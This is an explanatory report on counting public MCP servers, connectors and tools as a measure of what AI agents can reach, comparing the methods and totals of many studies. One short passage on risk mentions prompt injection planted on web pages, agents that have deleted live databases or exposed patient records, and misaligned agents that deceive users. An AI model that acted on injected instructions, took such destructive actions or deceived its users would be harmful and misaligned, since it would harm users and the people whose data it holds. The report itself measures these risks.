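# Counting tool integrations as a measure of what AI agents can reach

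## What agent integrations are and what counting them is meant to show

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools. A tool is a single function, such as reading a file or sending an email. Developers package tools into integrations, which are ready-made links between agents and an outside system, and publish many of them in registries, which are catalogues anyone can search. The dominant open format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that AI applications use to find and call tools. Because the registries are public, their integrations are easy to count, and researchers have begun to treat the counts as a sign of how much agents can do. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers, about 36 times as many as thirteen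 months earlier. Stein concluded that the range of actions open to agents is growing rapidly.

The number of integrations is indirect evidence of the range of systems agents can act on. Inferring that range from the count can produce an overestimate, because a listed integration may not work, or an underestimate, because an agent may act on a system with no published integration.

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began building MCP in the summer of 2024. Anthropic released it as open source that November, and in December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that developers downloaded MCP's software libraries more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with a little over 90 million in November 2025. These downloads are evidence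 of a great deal of building, but they show little about what agents can reach, since the same library can be used in a weather lookup and a payment system.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "move my meeting with Ariel to Thursday" into an AI application. The language model inside the application only produces output, so other software has to turn that output into a change in the user's calendar.

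The protocol's own overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), calls the application the host. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the host creates a client for each server, which is a component that holds the connection. Google runs an MCP server for Calendar, and Google's *Configure the Calendar MCP server* lists nine tools on it. Four change something (`create_event`, `update_event`, `delete_event` and `respond_to_event`), and the other five read or search.

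Before the request can succeed, the user has to connect the two by adding the server's web address to the application and signing in to Google in a browser. Google then issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to its later messages. The token carries scopes, which are named permissions, such as one for reading events and a broader one for changing them.

The client now sends the server a `tools/list` request. The reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the inputs it accepts. The application combines this list with the tools from every other server it has connected to and gives the model access to them all.

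The model compares the user's request with the descriptions and picks a tool. Here it would probably need two calls, `list_events` to find the meeting and then `update_event` with the meeting's identifier and the new time. For each call, the client sends a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and arguments. The sample call in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* has the user's access token in its header. Any field the call leaves blank stays unchanged in the calendar.

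Before acting, the server can request further input, such as a confirmation. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Google uses this mechanism for sensitive actions, including changes to shared events. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a call, but leaves the design to each application. Claude, Anthropic's AI application, asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that in Auto mode, actions can run without the user's approval unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires it.

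If the call passes these checks, the server changes the event and returns a result. The application hands the result to the model, which tells the user that the meeting is now on Thursday.

Older accounts of this sequence, such as *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025), also include an opening handshake followed by a lasting session. The July 2026 release removed both the handshake and the session, and each message now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients can still list and call tools, so a count of servers or tools has the same units before and after the change.

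The sample request for listing tools in Google's *MCP Reference* contains no access token, unlike the sample tool call, and Google's troubleshooting advice covers the case in which `tools/list` succeeds but `tools/call` then fails with an authorisation error. A crawler's count of nine tools from such a list therefore doesn't show that any agent may use them. The protocol also allows servers to list only the tools that the caller has permission to use, so tool totals from two servers are not always comparable.

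An MCP server often has to send its own request to the service it connects to, and *Is that allowed?* (Stack Overflow, 2026) points out that the protocol does not govern how that request is authorized. The server might pass on the user's limited rights or use a key with much wider ones, and its listing and tool names may not show which.

### Five kinds of integration

A local MCP server runs on the user's own machine and takes its credentials from that machine's environment. A remote server runs at a web address and typically serves many clients at once. If it restricts access, it normally uses tokens of the kind just described. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so some servers may require no credentials.

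A connector is an integration that an AI product or an organisation offers its users, who usually turn it on by logging in. In Claude, users activate the Calendar connector by logging in to Google, but on business plans an owner must first enable it for the organisation. A plain API integration sends requests directly to a service's programming interface, without using MCP. The Google connector in Claude Tag, an Anthropic product in public beta that brings Claude into team channels, works this way. It calls Google's web interfaces with a credential that belongs to Claude rather than to a team member.

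An agent-to-agent (A2A) endpoint is a web address where one agent can send tasks to another under the A2A protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that MCP connects agents to tools, while A2A connects them to other agents. The sending agent may therefore be able to indirectly use tools that are not on its own list.

These kinds overlap, as Google Calendar shows. Google publishes an MCP server for it. The directory page for Claude's connector, Anthropic's *Google Calendar*, lists tools such as `create_event` and `suggest_time`, the same names Google's server uses. Claude Tag has its direct link. Stein records that an independent developer had put an unofficial Calendar server on GitHub as early as December 2024. A cataloguer could count four integrations here, or more if careless, but they all lead to the same calendar service.

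### Reach, and the distance from a listing to an action

An agent's reach is the set of operations it can carry out on outside systems. Available reach is what the agent could be connected to, granted reach is what someone has connected it to and authorised it to do, and exercised reach is what it actually does on those systems. Much confusion about integration counts comes from mixing up these three forms.

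In the calendar example, all nine of Google's tools belong to the available reach of any agent whose application supports the server. If the user grants only the read scopes, the agent's granted reach excludes `update_event`, and the server should reject a call to that tool and name the missing scope. The application can then ask the user to grant it. The connection also inherits the user's permissions, so an agent working for an assistant who manages a director's calendar can reach more than the same agent working for an intern. An administrator's block applies even if the user approves the action. The agent's exercised reach in this example is moving one meeting to Thursday.

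A public registry provides evidence only about the reach available to agents. A listed integration must meet several conditions before it has an effect in the world, and each condition rules out some integrations.

| Stage | What is true of the integration | What an observer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | A registry has an entry for it | The registry |
| Working | The software runs and returns its tools | A test connection |
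| Distinct | It does not duplicate another entry | The code, the address and the system behind it |
| Installed | Someone has added it to an agent | Download or connection records |
| Authorised | It has the credentials and permissions that it needs | Tokens, scopes and administrators' settings |
| Called | An agent has used one of its tools | Logs of the application or the server |
| Consequential | A call has changed something that matters | Records of the outside system, and a judgement about them |

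Outsiders can check the first three rows of the table if they are patient. Package hosts, AI companies and the organisations that run agents hold most of the evidence for the remaining rows, so most published figures cover the top of the table, even though the bottom rows are more interesting.

Let *L* be the number of listings, and let *s*₁ to *s*₆ be the shares that pass each of the six steps down the table. The number of listed integrations through which agents do something consequential is then *L* × *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₆. This number grows at the same rate as *L* only while the product of the shares stays constant. For example, if listings rise from 2,000 to 20,000 while the working share falls from 80% to 20%, and nothing else changes, listings grow tenfold but working integrations grow only two and a half times, from 1,600 to 4,000.

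The formula also leaves out integrations that companies write for their own use and never list, which enter the chain lower down. It leaves out access that needs no dedicated integration as well. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or through code with the right token. A count of listings would include only the dedicated tool.

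### Why anyone wants the number

The case for counting tools rests on an argument about harm. Stein separates three properties of an agent. Autonomy is how far the agent proceeds without human direction, which depends on how it is configured. Voice assistants such as Siri stop for the user at most steps, while a coding agent can run through many steps from one prompt. Goal complexity is the ability to break a large objective into parts and pursue it over time, which depends on the underlying model and its memory. Tools define the action space, which is the set of actions the agent can take.

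The action space affects several kinds of risk, including misuse, mistakes and misalignment. An attacker can plant hostile instructions on a web page, but an agent encounters them only if it has a tool that opens the page, and it can send the attacker money only if it has a tool that makes payments. Agents in commercial use have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records, which was possible because they had tools for irreversible operations. With misalignment, where an agent pursues something its users did not intend, Stein attributes the tendency to the model and the opportunity to the tools. An agent that can only analyse may deceive its user but cannot itself act on the deception.

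This last point holds for direct action only. A user deceived by an agent can carry out the harmful step for it, and a tool count would not include that. Still, the main premise, that software which affects the world through tools can directly do only what those tools permit, is hard to dispute because it is nearly true by definition.

An agent's reach does not necessarily grow in proportion to its number of tools. Stein names five shifts that enlarge the action space and amplify risk: from tools that read to tools that act, from constrained to open environments, from low to high stakes, from small-scale to widespread use, and from human-written to AI-written tools. The number of tools is not among them. The tool count also doesn't measure the other two properties, since it stays the same when a user switches Claude from manual approval to Auto mode or replaces a weak model with a strong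 one.

Counting public tools is still useful because it can give early notice of what ordinary users will soon have. The unofficial Calendar server of December 2024 preceded Anthropic's built-in version by four months and OpenAI's by eight. Stein developed the method partly in a trial with the UK's financial authorities, who wanted warning of agents that make payments. A regulator can learn that a new activity has begun when the first payment tools appear, even if the total is a poor guide to its size.

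### What a good proxy has to do

A count of integrations is a proxy for an agent's reach, which is harder to observe. Whether it is a good proxy depends on four tests, and the results may differ for available, granted and exercised reach.

To measure what agents can reach, a count of tool integrations should cover most of the actions available to them. Public MCP repositories omit custom integrations and companies' internal tools, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound on those actions. A lower bound is useful if the missing part is small or at least steady, but nobody can establish either from public repositories alone.

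The count should also rise and fall with reach. Stein's growth series adds new servers by creation date to the existing total, so it can't fall, even in a month when users disconnect half their tools. Checking whether a rise in the count reflects a rise in reach requires a second measure, closer to use. Stein compared downloads with use and found that software and IT tools accounted for 90% of MCP server downloads on two package hosts and 80% of recorded uses on Smithery, a registry that also tracks use. These shares agree fairly well, but the comparison covers only the mix of tools in one period, so it doesn't show whether the totals move together.

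Third, the number must be hard to inflate. Publishing a server takes little effort, and registry operators have reason to welcome a long catalogue. When Guo and colleagues collected the entries of six MCP marketplaces in 2025, fewer than half remained after they removed placeholders, inactive copies and projects without runnable code. Publishing has since become even easier. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of servers created in January 2025 and 62% of those created in February 2026. An AI-written server may work well, but it is weaker evidence that anyone needed it than a hand-written one would have been two years ago.

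Finally, one unit of the count should mean the same thing over time. An MCP server can add or drop tools without changing the number of servers, and a tool that moves one calendar event counts the same as a tool that operates a whole desktop. If agents learn to write reliable tools for themselves as needed, their reach would grow while developers published fewer integrations. Stein accepts that the method would then stop being useful.

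## How public servers and connectors are counted

No complete list of public MCP servers exists. A developer can publish one by putting code on GitHub, uploading a package or hosting it at a public web address, and doesn't have to tell anyone. A researcher who wants a total has to search several places, decide which results are really servers, and merge duplicates. Totals published since 2025 range from about 8,000 to more than 400,000, and much of the difference comes from these choices.

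### Three places to look

Registries are the most convenient source. Many have an interface that returns their entries page by page, and a crawler can read the web pages of the others. An entry typically gives a server's name, a description and a link to its code or address. Registries can include remote servers whose code is not public, but they omit servers that nobody submitted, and a crawler may not retrieve every entry. Guo and colleagues encountered capped search results, request limits and CAPTCHAs on the marketplaces they crawled in 2025. They retrieved 18% more entries by varying their keywords and spreading requests over several IP addresses.

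Registries also differ widely in what they list. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) compares MCP.so, PulseMCP and Glama, and finds 862 servers that appear on all three and 3,494 that appear only on MCP.so. A single registry's total is therefore a poor estimate of how many public servers exist, but adding the registries' totals together counts shared servers more than once.

The second place to look is GitHub, where most developers keep their code in repositories (project folders with their history). A researcher can search for words, such as "mcp server" in a project's description, or for signs of MCP in the code. For *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) searched for configuration files that describe how to publish or start a server, and for code that loads MCP's software libraries. Code search finds servers that were never listed in a registry. It also returns tutorials, documentation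 and abandoned experiments, and it can't find a server whose owner keeps the code private.

The third source is package registries, from which developers install code. The largest are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Neither has a category for MCP servers, so researchers have to guess from names and keywords. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, took every npm package with "mcp" in its name and kept only those that depend on a known MCP library. This excludes unrelated packages that happen to have "mcp" in their names, but it would also exclude a server whose author wrote the protocol code without a known library.

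Many servers are missing from package registries, which list software that is ready to install. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, identified only 5,143 servers on npm or PyPI among the 74,101 in an index called MCP Observatory. Using most of the others requires copying the repository and running it.

Tounoussi and colleagues combined all three routes, using five MCP registries, six package registries and code search. After merging projects with the same repository address, they had 78,302 by 23 June 2026. They call these projects candidates because they have not yet measured how many are servers.

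### From candidates to verified servers

Stein checked the candidate servers and excluded most of them. The search covered GitHub repositories that had the phrase "mcp server" in their name, description, tags or README (the introductory file) and at least one star (a bookmark from another user). Stein added the entries from Smithery, whose interface is permissive, and used two curated lists to check for missing prominent servers. Every server from those lists had already turned up on GitHub or Smithery.

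Together these sources produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates and projects with no stars, then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check that each remaining entry was an actual server and not documentation or unrelated code. A server also had to describe its tools clearly in its README or description. About a quarter of the candidates passed, leaving 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. GitHub supplied 16,956 of the servers.

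These rules make the result more trustworthy but bias it toward servers that someone has documented and at least one other person has noticed. Many servers have hardly any audience. Only 13,966 of the candidates that Tounoussi and colleagues found were GitHub projects with ten or more stars. A new server that its author uses every day but nobody else has seen would fail Stein's test.

For servers created before October 2025, Stein recorded the tools on 1 October 2025, and for newer ones on 1 February 2026. The total therefore leaves out any tools added to the older servers after 1 October.

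### How the official MCP Registry works

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project opened its own registry as a preview in September 2025. The launch announcement presents the registry as a primary source that other catalogues can copy and build on. It stores metadata, a short description of each server and where to find it, but no server code.

To list a server in the registry, a developer first makes the software public, either as a package on a service such as npm or as a remote server at an open web address. The developer then writes a `server.json` file with the server's unique name, location and startup instructions. Before the registry accepts the entry, the developer has to prove control of the namespace, the first part of the name. If the name starts with `io.github.` followed by an account name, the developer has to prove ownership of that GitHub account. If the name is based on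 a web domain, as in `com.example/server`, the developer has to verify the domain through its DNS records or its website.

Requiring publishers to prove that they control a namespace makes it hard to publish under another company's name, but it doesn't show that the software works, is safe or does what its description claims. The Model Context Protocol documentation leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy the registry's entries. Maintainers can remove spam and malicious servers by hand, relying partly on user reports. The registry doesn't accept servers that run only on private networks.

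Marketplaces are meant to fetch new entries regularly, perhaps once an hour, and AI applications are meant to read the marketplaces instead of the registry. Publishing a server once can therefore add it to many catalogues. According to the documentation, the registry's data may be reset while it is in preview, so a sudden drop in its count would not necessarily mean that servers had disappeared.

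In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) read the whole registry through its interface in August 2026. The interface returned 72,606 records over 727 pages of up to 100 records each. The registry keeps a separate record for every published version of a server, so these records covered only 21,643 servers. Counting each record as a server would have overstated the number of servers more than threefold.

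The error would also grow over time, because each new release adds a record even if no new server appears. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) traces 9,273 past versions of 515 servers, an average of 18 per server.

About 73% of Kraishan's version records listed a package and 36% listed a remote address. Schipper's count of 5,143 packaged servers looks low given that 73%, even allowing for packages hosted outside npm and PyPI. No record contained a tool definition because the registry has no field for one, so counting tools requires reading the servers' code or connecting to them.

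### Why the totals disagree

Suppose a company keeps three servers in one repository. Each server has eight tools and has had five releases. Two of the servers also run at web addresses, and four marketplaces each list all three. One could correctly count this as one repository, two endpoints (web addresses), three servers, twelve listings, fifteen version records or twenty-four tools. Published totals use all six units.

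The largest collection is that of Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, who crawled 17 marketplaces, several of them Chinese. The latest total comes from a market-tracking site, in AgentMarketIndex's *Which MCP servers are actually installed?*

| Date | Count by | Searched | Unit and total |
|---|---|---|---|
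| June–July 2025 | Li and Gao | Five MCP registries and npm | 67,057 servers, apparently without merging across registries |
| July–September 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Six marketplaces | 17,630 entries, merged but unfiltered |
| October 2025 and February 2026 | Stein | GitHub, Smithery and two lists | 73,338 candidates; 19,388 verified servers; 177,436 tools |
| 23 June 2026 | Tounoussi and colleagues | Five MCP registries, six package registries, code search | 78,302 candidate projects |
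| August 2026 | Kraishan | Official MCP Registry | 21,643 servers; 72,606 version records |
| 6 September 2026 | Schipper | MCP Observatory's index | 74,101 servers, mostly repositories |
| Published October 2026 | Tang and colleagues | 17 marketplaces | 414,733 records; 124,267 projects; 1,328,233 tools |
| 5 December 2026 | AgentMarketIndex | Official MCP Registry, with a few additions | 78,140 listings |

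The totals in the first two rows differ mostly because they count different units. One is almost four times the other, even though both teams collected their data in the summer of 2025 and shared four sources. Guo and colleagues had not yet filtered their entries, but they had already merged copies of the same project. Before merging, the server totals of their six marketplaces add up to 47,426. Li and Gao seem to have added up their registries' lists, including MCP Store, which alone had more than 20,000 servers. Guo and colleagues' total is also slightly uncertain, because the paper gives 17,630 in its summary and 17,313, including 363 clients, in its detailed results.

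Merging had an even larger effect on the 2026 collection. Tang and colleagues linked 368,754 of their 414,733 records to a usable repository. Those records led to 124,267 different projects with accessible code, so each project appeared about three times on average. One Chinese marketplace, mcpmarket.cn, had 134,905 usable records, more than the number of distinct projects on all 17 marketplaces together. Thousands of its entries must therefore have shared a repository with another entry or led to code that the team could not retrieve.

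Counts of different units are easily confused. When Tang and colleagues compare their dataset with earlier ones, they put their 368,754 listings in the same column as Stein's 19,388 verified servers. Their comparable figure would be 124,267, though the entries it counts passed a weaker test than Stein's.

Counting repositories can miss remote servers, because they can run without public code. Tang and colleagues found 10,338 records on Smithery but could link only 2,906 to a usable repository, and remote servers may account for part of the gap. *MCPEvol-Bench* instead counted the endpoints of remote servers, and its keyword searches on Smithery returned 1,869 unique ones. Counting repositories can also understate the number of servers because one repository can contain several. Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 servers from 13,051 repositories.

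Tool totals depend on where the researcher looks for tools. Stein took them from READMEs and descriptions and found about nine per server. Tang and colleagues wrote software that recognises tool definitions in seven programming languages, and found about twelve per project. Their total is 7.5 times Stein's, mostly because they covered almost six times as many projects. Tounoussi and colleagues' 284,845 tool records aren't directly comparable with these totals, because a tool may have one record from a registry's description and another from a test connection.

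Even a clean tool count is a poor measure of the variety of things agents can do. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that all send an email through Gmail. They grouped tools that perform the same operation on the same kind of resource, and 953,172 tools fell into 58,915 groups. The number of groups is a better measure of the breadth of agents' reach. In a check of 200 tools, 87% were in the right group.

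These differences make it risky to calculate growth from two different studies. Only a count repeated with the same method can show growth. Because the counts in the table came from different searches with different filters, they suggest that the number of projects fell by 5% between June and September 2026 and then rose by two thirds within weeks, neither of which happened.

### What the totals of late 2026 contain

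Schipper's 74,101 counts servers, not versions. The servers in MCP Observatory together averaged 3,657 releases a day in the thirty days before the snapshot, or about 110,000 in all, which is more than the entire count. The total is larger than Kraishan's because the index reaches beyond the official registry. Only 18,946 of its servers carried a sign of being in that registry, fairly close to the 21,643 Kraishan found in August. Most of the rest are repositories.

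Real growth also contributed, since developers were publishing servers faster, regardless of the total. Schipper counted 2,539 new repositories with an MCP server in February 2026, 5,120 in April, 9,441 in June and 12,621 in August. These are lower bounds, because the index lacks a creation date for some servers and a crawler takes time to find new ones.

AgentMarketIndex's count of 78,140 is harder to explain. The site says these are deduplicated listings from the official registry, plus a few from a catalogue of paid services. Its totals for the two catalogues overlap by only 127 entries, so merging them can't explain the number. If the figure is right, the registry grew from 21,643 servers in August to 78,140 in early December, an increase of roughly 14,000 or more a month.

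Growth on that scale is possible. In February 2026 Stein judged the official registry to be about a tenth of the size of Smithery. By August the number of servers in the registry was about twice the number of records that Tang and colleagues found on Smithery. But in September only about a quarter of the servers in Schipper's index were in the official registry. A gain of 14,000 a month would mean that either far more developers had begun to register their servers or many new entries were remote servers with no public repository.

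The make-up of the listings somewhat supports the second possibility. AgentMarketIndex could read npm or PyPI download figures for only 24,806 of them. If the rest are real servers, most of the growth since August came from servers that agents reach at a web address or install from outside npm and PyPI.

The figure does not fit a count of versions well either. The registry had gathered 72,606 version records in about a year, and at that average pace it would have passed 90,000 by December. A list of versions would also tend to show a popular package several times in a row, since each version would carry the same download figure, yet the names at the top of the site's ranking are all different. The published figures do not settle the matter, but someone could do so by reading the registry on one day and counting server names and version records separately, as Kraishan did. Until then, 21,643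 and 78,140 should not be used as two points on a growth curve.

### The directories of AI products

AI companies also run their own directories of connectors. The plan for the official registry allowed for such directories, which would copy its entries and select those that suit a particular application. The directories vary widely in size. Tang and colleagues found only 199 entries in the marketplace of Cline, a coding agent.

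*Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reported more than 10,000 MCP connectors for Claude in November 2026. Two months earlier, a headline from the news site BleepingComputer, recorded in *Claudeを「置き場」にしてしまう発想* (claudenewsjp, 2026), had put the number of plugins and connectors at more than 2,000. The fivefold rise could reflect a surge in submissions, but the two figures may also cover different things. The earlier figure refers to plugins and connectors in Anthropic's marketplace, while the later one refers to connectors "available for Claude", which is a looser description.

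Publishing a Claude plugin requires more than publishing to the official registry. Blanco (2026) reports in *Anthropic abre el portal de plugins para Claude* that Anthropic opened a submission portal on 25 September 2026 to developers with a paid Claude plan. Each submission goes through a review that includes automatic validation and a safety scan. After publication, the developer can see how often users install the plugin and how often it appears in searches.

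An entry in a company's reviewed directory is better evidence of available reach than an entry in an open registry, because someone has checked it and ordinary users can turn it on with a few clicks. The directory's total can still differ from the number of outside systems, because a Claude plugin may contain connectors, skills (written instructions for carrying out a task) or both, and a plugin with only skills adds no new connection. The company can also change the total by loosening its rules or counting a new kind of entry.

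Outsiders can do little to check these figures. The 17 marketplaces that Tang and colleagues crawled do not include Claude's directory or ChatGPT's, so the figures for both depend largely on what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose. A directory also doesn't limit what its users can connect. As in the calendar example, a person can add a remote server by typing in its address, whether or not the directory lists it.

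## Abandoned, duplicate and changed servers

To count the distinct, working servers in a registry, researchers have tested whether each entry contains a server, whether the server starts and whether it copies another. The share of entries that passes depends heavily on the test.

### Entries without a usable server

Guo and colleagues crawled six marketplaces between 26 July and 12 September 2025 and filtered the entries. Their software first merged entries that seemed to describe the same project by comparing their GitHub addresses, the wording of their descriptions, their authors and their licences. It then excluded a project if its repository held only an initial commit and an empty README, if it was a fork (a copy of someone else's repository) with no commits of its own, if it matched a boilerplate template, or if its last commit was more than twelve months old. It flagged projects with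 fewer than five source files for review.

By this standard 49.1% of all entries were valid. The shares for servers varied widely between marketplaces:

| Marketplace | Server entries | Valid servers | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP.so | 16,646 | 7,223 | 43.4% |
| MCP Market | 14,280 | 3,765 | 26.4% |
| Smithery | 6,751 | 2,588 | 38.3% |
| PulseMCP | 6,013 | 3,576 | 59.5% |
| MCP Servers | 2,136 | 997 | 46.7% |
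| Cursor Directory | 1,600 | 1,197 | 74.8% |

The share of valid servers varies too much between marketplaces for a single discount to convert each marketplace's total into a count of valid servers. MCP Market had the lowest share and contributed most of the growth during the crawl, so the raw growth figures probably overstated the growth in usable servers. The five marketplaces other than MCP.so had 30,780 server entries in total, but only 837 valid servers that were not also on MCP.so.

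The paper gives two totals for entries that passed its filter, 8,656 of 17,630 and 8,401 of 17,313, or about half in each case. The valid counts differ by 255, as do the paper's two figures for rejected servers, 8,635 and 8,890, so the totals may come from two runs of the filter. A manual check of 500 entries found the filter 93.5% accurate. If that rate held for all 16,950 servers, the filter misclassified about 1,100 of them. Some of these were probably genuine small projects, since a working MCP server can fit in a single file.

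Guo and colleagues report that 21.9% of the valid servers, about 1,765, had been inactive for over a year, but this is weak evidence that developers had abandoned a fifth of MCP servers. The study's own rule should have excluded such projects. The crawl also ended less than ten months after Anthropic released MCP, so a project idle for more than a year must have had its last commit before the protocol was public. These entries may link to older software that someone listed as a server, or the dates may be wrong.

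Inactivity is an imperfect sign of failure. A server that converts units may need no updates for years, while one that depends on a fast-changing web service can break within weeks of its last commit. In August 2026 Kraishan found that the median repository behind the official registry had received new code only 16 days earlier. But many of those servers were new, so recent activity is weak evidence of how long their owners will maintain them.

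Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, collected 17,972 candidate projects from GitHub and four marketplaces between April and July 2025. They dropped 3,699 that had no working link or no code for starting a server, then 3,450 that offered no tools. Removing 702 duplicates left 10,121 servers, or 56% of the candidates. This is close to the result of Guo and colleagues, who checked whether projects were maintained, not whether they offered tools. Their filter could therefore pass a new, busy project with no tools yet, while the filter Zha and colleagues used could pass an abandoned server that still had a working link and a list of tools.

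### Missing code and failed starts

Of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census of the official registry, 17,190 had a usable GitHub address. For 2,548 of these, or 15%, the repository no longer existed at that address, although the registry was less than a year old. Some of these servers may still work, because a package on npm can stay available after its repository is gone, and a remote server can keep running after its owner makes the code private. But outsiders can no longer inspect the code, and a user who finds a fault has nowhere obvious to report it.

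Dead entries also accumulate, because publishers cannot delete a server they have listed, according to the Model Context Protocol registry's documentation. Sinha (2026), in *MCP Registry Census*, counted 268 servers that were still listed on 28 August 2026 although their publishers had marked them as deprecated. Another 394 gave neither a package nor a web address, so agents cannot connect to them. Sinha's program reads the entries without contacting any server, so 394 is a lower bound on the number that agents can't use.

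Finding out whether a server works requires starting it, which is laborious for a large collection because each server has its own dependencies and settings. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University automated the job in *MCPZoo*. They gathered 129,059 entries from eight catalogues and reduced them to 56,053 distinct servers. An AI agent read each server's code, worked out what it needed and wrote instructions for packaging it in a container, an isolated environment with everything the program requires. If the build failed, the agent read the error log, changed the instructions and tried again, up to a fixed limit. The team then checked that the container ran and that the server answered basic requests, including one for its list of tools. By December 2025, 16,356 of the distinct servers (29%) had passed.

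Much of the same team repeated the exercise seven months later in *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026). They used several agents to diagnose and repair faults in both the build and the running server, then tested each server by exchanging real protocol messages with it. They collected 113,927 servers, of which 64,611 were unique, and got more than 37,288 running. That was about 58% of the unique servers, double the earlier share. Servers are unlikely to have become twice as reliable in seven months, so most of the improvement probably came from better repairs.

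The repairs make it less clear what "working" means. A person who downloads one of these servers and follows its README may fail where the repair agents succeeded, so 58% is too high as an estimate of how many servers work as published. The figure may be about right for a capable coding agent, which could make similar repairs itself. The result also depends on the order of the steps, because Wu and colleagues kept one representative from each group of similar servers before testing. If the representative was broken but a fork of it worked, the whole group counted as a failure.

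Servers that pass the test may still reject an agent's calls, since most MCP servers depend on a private API key or a third-party service, according to *MCPEvol-Bench*. The agent's client application may also be unable to connect. In August 2025, Guo and colleagues found that only 95 of 341 MCP clients supported streamable HTTP, the recommended method of communicating with remote servers. The other 246 could not reach a working server that offered only this method.

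Remote servers that pass a test can fail later. *MCPEvol-Bench* tested 1,869 remote servers from Smithery every week for twelve weeks, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. (The paper's introduction describes 20.7% of the servers as unavailable, but that figure is the drop in percentage points, and 48% were failing by the last week.) The most common errors were rejected requests and internal server faults, which the paper attributes to compatibility problems as the software changed. Some of the rejections may have come from a mismatch with the researchers' client, in which case another application could still have used the server.

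The decline is about 3% of the remaining servers each week. Suppose developers publish 1,000 working servers every week and 3% of the live ones fail each week. After one year the registry lists 52,000 servers, of which about 26,500 work. After two years it lists 104,000, of which about 31,900 work. The listings have doubled, but the number of working servers has grown by only a fifth. Real losses probably slow once the most fragile servers have gone, so the example exaggerates the gap. But any count that adds new servers without removing dead ones will increasingly overstate how many work.

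### Servers that change under the same name

A server can stay online but change after a researcher counts it. Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web address. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

Kraishan classes 40.6% of the 8,900 servers as having changed silently: their names and identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. This figure includes harmless edits, because any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even if the developer only corrected a sentence. Descriptions had changed at 36.4% of the servers. The more serious finding is that 370 servers (4.2%) moved their remote endpoint to a different host. An agent connected under the old name could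 then send its requests, and perhaps its credentials, to another machine. Kraishan expects that most of these moves were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

These percentages apply only to servers with several versions. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers had changed their advertised details and 1.7% had moved to a different host. Neither figure includes changes to the tools themselves, because the registry does not record tool definitions. A developer could add a tool that deletes files without changing anything Kraishan compared.

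*MCPEvol-Bench* fills part of that gap by following the tools of 515 servers through their releases on npm. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn 22.1%, and the average number of tools per server had risen. A count of servers would have stayed at 515, even though what an agent could do with them changed considerably.

A researcher who reads a server's tools only once, when the server first appears, will miss more and more later additions and withdrawals. Repeating the whole count at fixed dates avoids this, but it takes far more work than adding new servers to an old list.

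### Copies and servers for the same system

Estimates of duplication range from 4% to 75%, mostly because researchers compare different things. Sinha looked for identical descriptions in the official registry and found that 74.6% were duplicates when every published version counted as an entry, but only 3.6% when each server counted once. Among servers that had tools, Zha and colleagues removed 6.5% as duplicates, while Wu and colleagues removed 57% of their entries.

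The procedure Wu and colleagues used explains some of the difference. They first standardised the repository addresses to identify projects listed in several catalogues. To catch forks, mirrors and copied code, they then converted text from each server's code and configuration into numerical vectors that represent its meaning, grouped servers with very similar vectors and kept one from each group. The 57% combines both steps, so it includes many ordinary repeat listings and can't be used as a rate of cloning.

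Servers can also overlap without sharing any code. Many, for example, each offer their own tool for sending email through Gmail. Comparing code will usually miss these functional duplicates. It can also wrongly flag two servers as duplicates because they were built from the same template and look almost identical, even if one connects to a payroll system and the other to a museum catalogue.

Because reach means operations on outside systems, it is better to count the distinct systems that servers connect to than the servers themselves. A registry with 40 servers for Gmail, 30 for GitHub, 29 for Slack and one for a hospital's booking system would have 100 servers but connect to only four systems. Adding 50 more Gmail servers would raise the server count by half without adding a system, while adding one server for a court's filing system would raise the server count by 1% and the number of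 systems by a quarter.

Functional duplicates still have some value. One Gmail server might only read messages while another can delete them, so a full count also needs to record the operations available on each system. Duplicates can also keep a system reachable when some of its servers fail. If each server has a 52% chance of working, as in the last week of the *MCPEvol-Bench* test, and failures are independent, at least one of ten servers for a system will work 99.9% of the time, compared with 52% for a system with a single server. Decay therefore mainly reduces the range of systems agents can reach, because systems with only one server have no backup. The independence assumption is optimistic, though, since a change to Gmail's own interface could break all ten of its servers at once.

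Finding the target system takes more work than counting names. A researcher can look at the web addresses that the code calls and the credentials it requires. A remote server's address is of limited help, because the Model Context Protocol documentation allows several registry entries to share one address and warns against merging them, since each can have its own settings. Some servers, such as one that connects to any database the user names, have no fixed target. The researcher also needs a rule for whether Google Workspace is one system or several, and must use the same rule in every count.

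### Estimating the servers that no registry lists

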